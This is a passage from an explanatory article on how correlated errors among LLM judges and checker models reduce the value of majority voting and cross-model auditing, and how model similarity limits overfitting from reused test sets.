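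The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items in the main experiment, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On three other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. An evaluator needs some correct answers to identify the best judge, but using correct answers to give better judges more weight barely improved the vote.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that if their errors had been unrelated, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. People were divided on many items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

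Choosing judges from different companies didn't remove the correlation between them. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

The number of effective votes describes noise, not accuracy. Kohli's panel had about two effective votes in both experiments, but it was right 72.0% of the time in one and 92.7% in the other.

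Ignoring shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten votes carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Treating the ten as independent would understate the standard error of their average by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 1.7. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only when the analysis ignored shared errors. The correlation was stronger among accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers.

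Hossain and colleagues add that the average correlation isn't enough to choose a voting method. Suppose that five of ten judges are identical copies and the other five are unrelated to them and to each other. The average correlation is 10/45 = 0.22, which gives 3.3 effective votes. Dropping four of the copies leaves six unrelated judges, and so six effective votes. If every pair had a correlation of 0.22 instead, dropping judges would reduce the number of effective votes.

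*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found that models often agreed on which papers to include in a literature review but were often wrong, so a majority vote would help little. It cites earlier work that instead kept a paper if any model selected it. This rule keeps more of the relevant papers but also more irrelevant ones.

### When disagreement is useful

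Low agreement can help when one model learns from another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model is fine-tuned for a task and then labels examples for a larger model to learn from. The larger model can end up more accurate than its teacher. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their teachers' 79.2%.

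Students improved more on tasks where they had been less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Differences in accuracy explain much of this, because when a teacher is far more accurate than its student, the two disagree more often and the student has more to learn. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement.

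Goel and colleagues also trained each larger model on correct labels to see where the improvement came from. When the version trained on correct labels was right and the teacher was wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it was drawing on knowledge it already had. When the teacher was right and that version was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Some of those answers may have been lucky, but the result suggests that students also learned things from their teachers that they wouldn't have learned from correct labels alone. Disagreement is useful only if the teacher is often right where the student is wrong, since a teacher that labelled examples at random would also disagree often but teach nothing.

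A checker also has to make different mistakes from the model it checks, and choosing one from a different model family doesn't guarantee this. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same evidence on 300 claims. Error consistency was 0.78 between Qwen 27B and Google's Gemma 31B, compared with 0.52 between Qwen 27B and Qwen 9B. When Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims. Both were less likely than Qwen 9B to rule on a claim, and often answered that the evidence was insufficient.

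Pavlíček and colleagues then added a second stage, in which some models quoted evidence for or against a claim and an auditor model decided what each quotation showed. Any verdict from this stage replaced the original judge's. When Qwen 27B was the judge and supplied the quotations, using Gemma instead of Qwen 27B as the auditor didn't make the second stage's errors more independent of the judge's. Error consistency between the judge and the second stage was 0.54 with Gemma and 0.43 with Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance.

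The second stage helped most when its errors differed most from the judge's. When Qwen 9B audited the Qwen 27B judge, their error consistency was 0.34, and the second stage raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. When Qwen 9B filled every role, including the judge's, error consistency was 0.65 and the gain was 3 points. But the 10-point gain only brought Qwen 27B to 186 correct verdicts, the same number Qwen 9B reached alone.

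### Similar models and reused tests

Similarity between models can also help evaluators by keeping a widely reused test reliable for longer. Every score on a finite test includes some luck. If researchers try thousands of models and keep the highest scorer, they will tend to choose one that was lucky on those particular questions. Two models that are right on almost the same questions also have almost the same luck, so testing the second adds little to the risk of choosing a model because it was lucky.

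In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues used the similarity between models to explain why years of competition on the ImageNet image collection had caused so little overfitting. They compared 66 models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated.

Researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and still have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of its true value, according to a standard calculation that ignores how similar the models are. Accounting for that similarity raised the number about fourfold. This guarantee applies to models that researchers choose without looking at earlier test scores, though Mania and colleagues also derived a bound for researchers who do look. The guarantee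 doesn't cover a model that learned the test questions during training.
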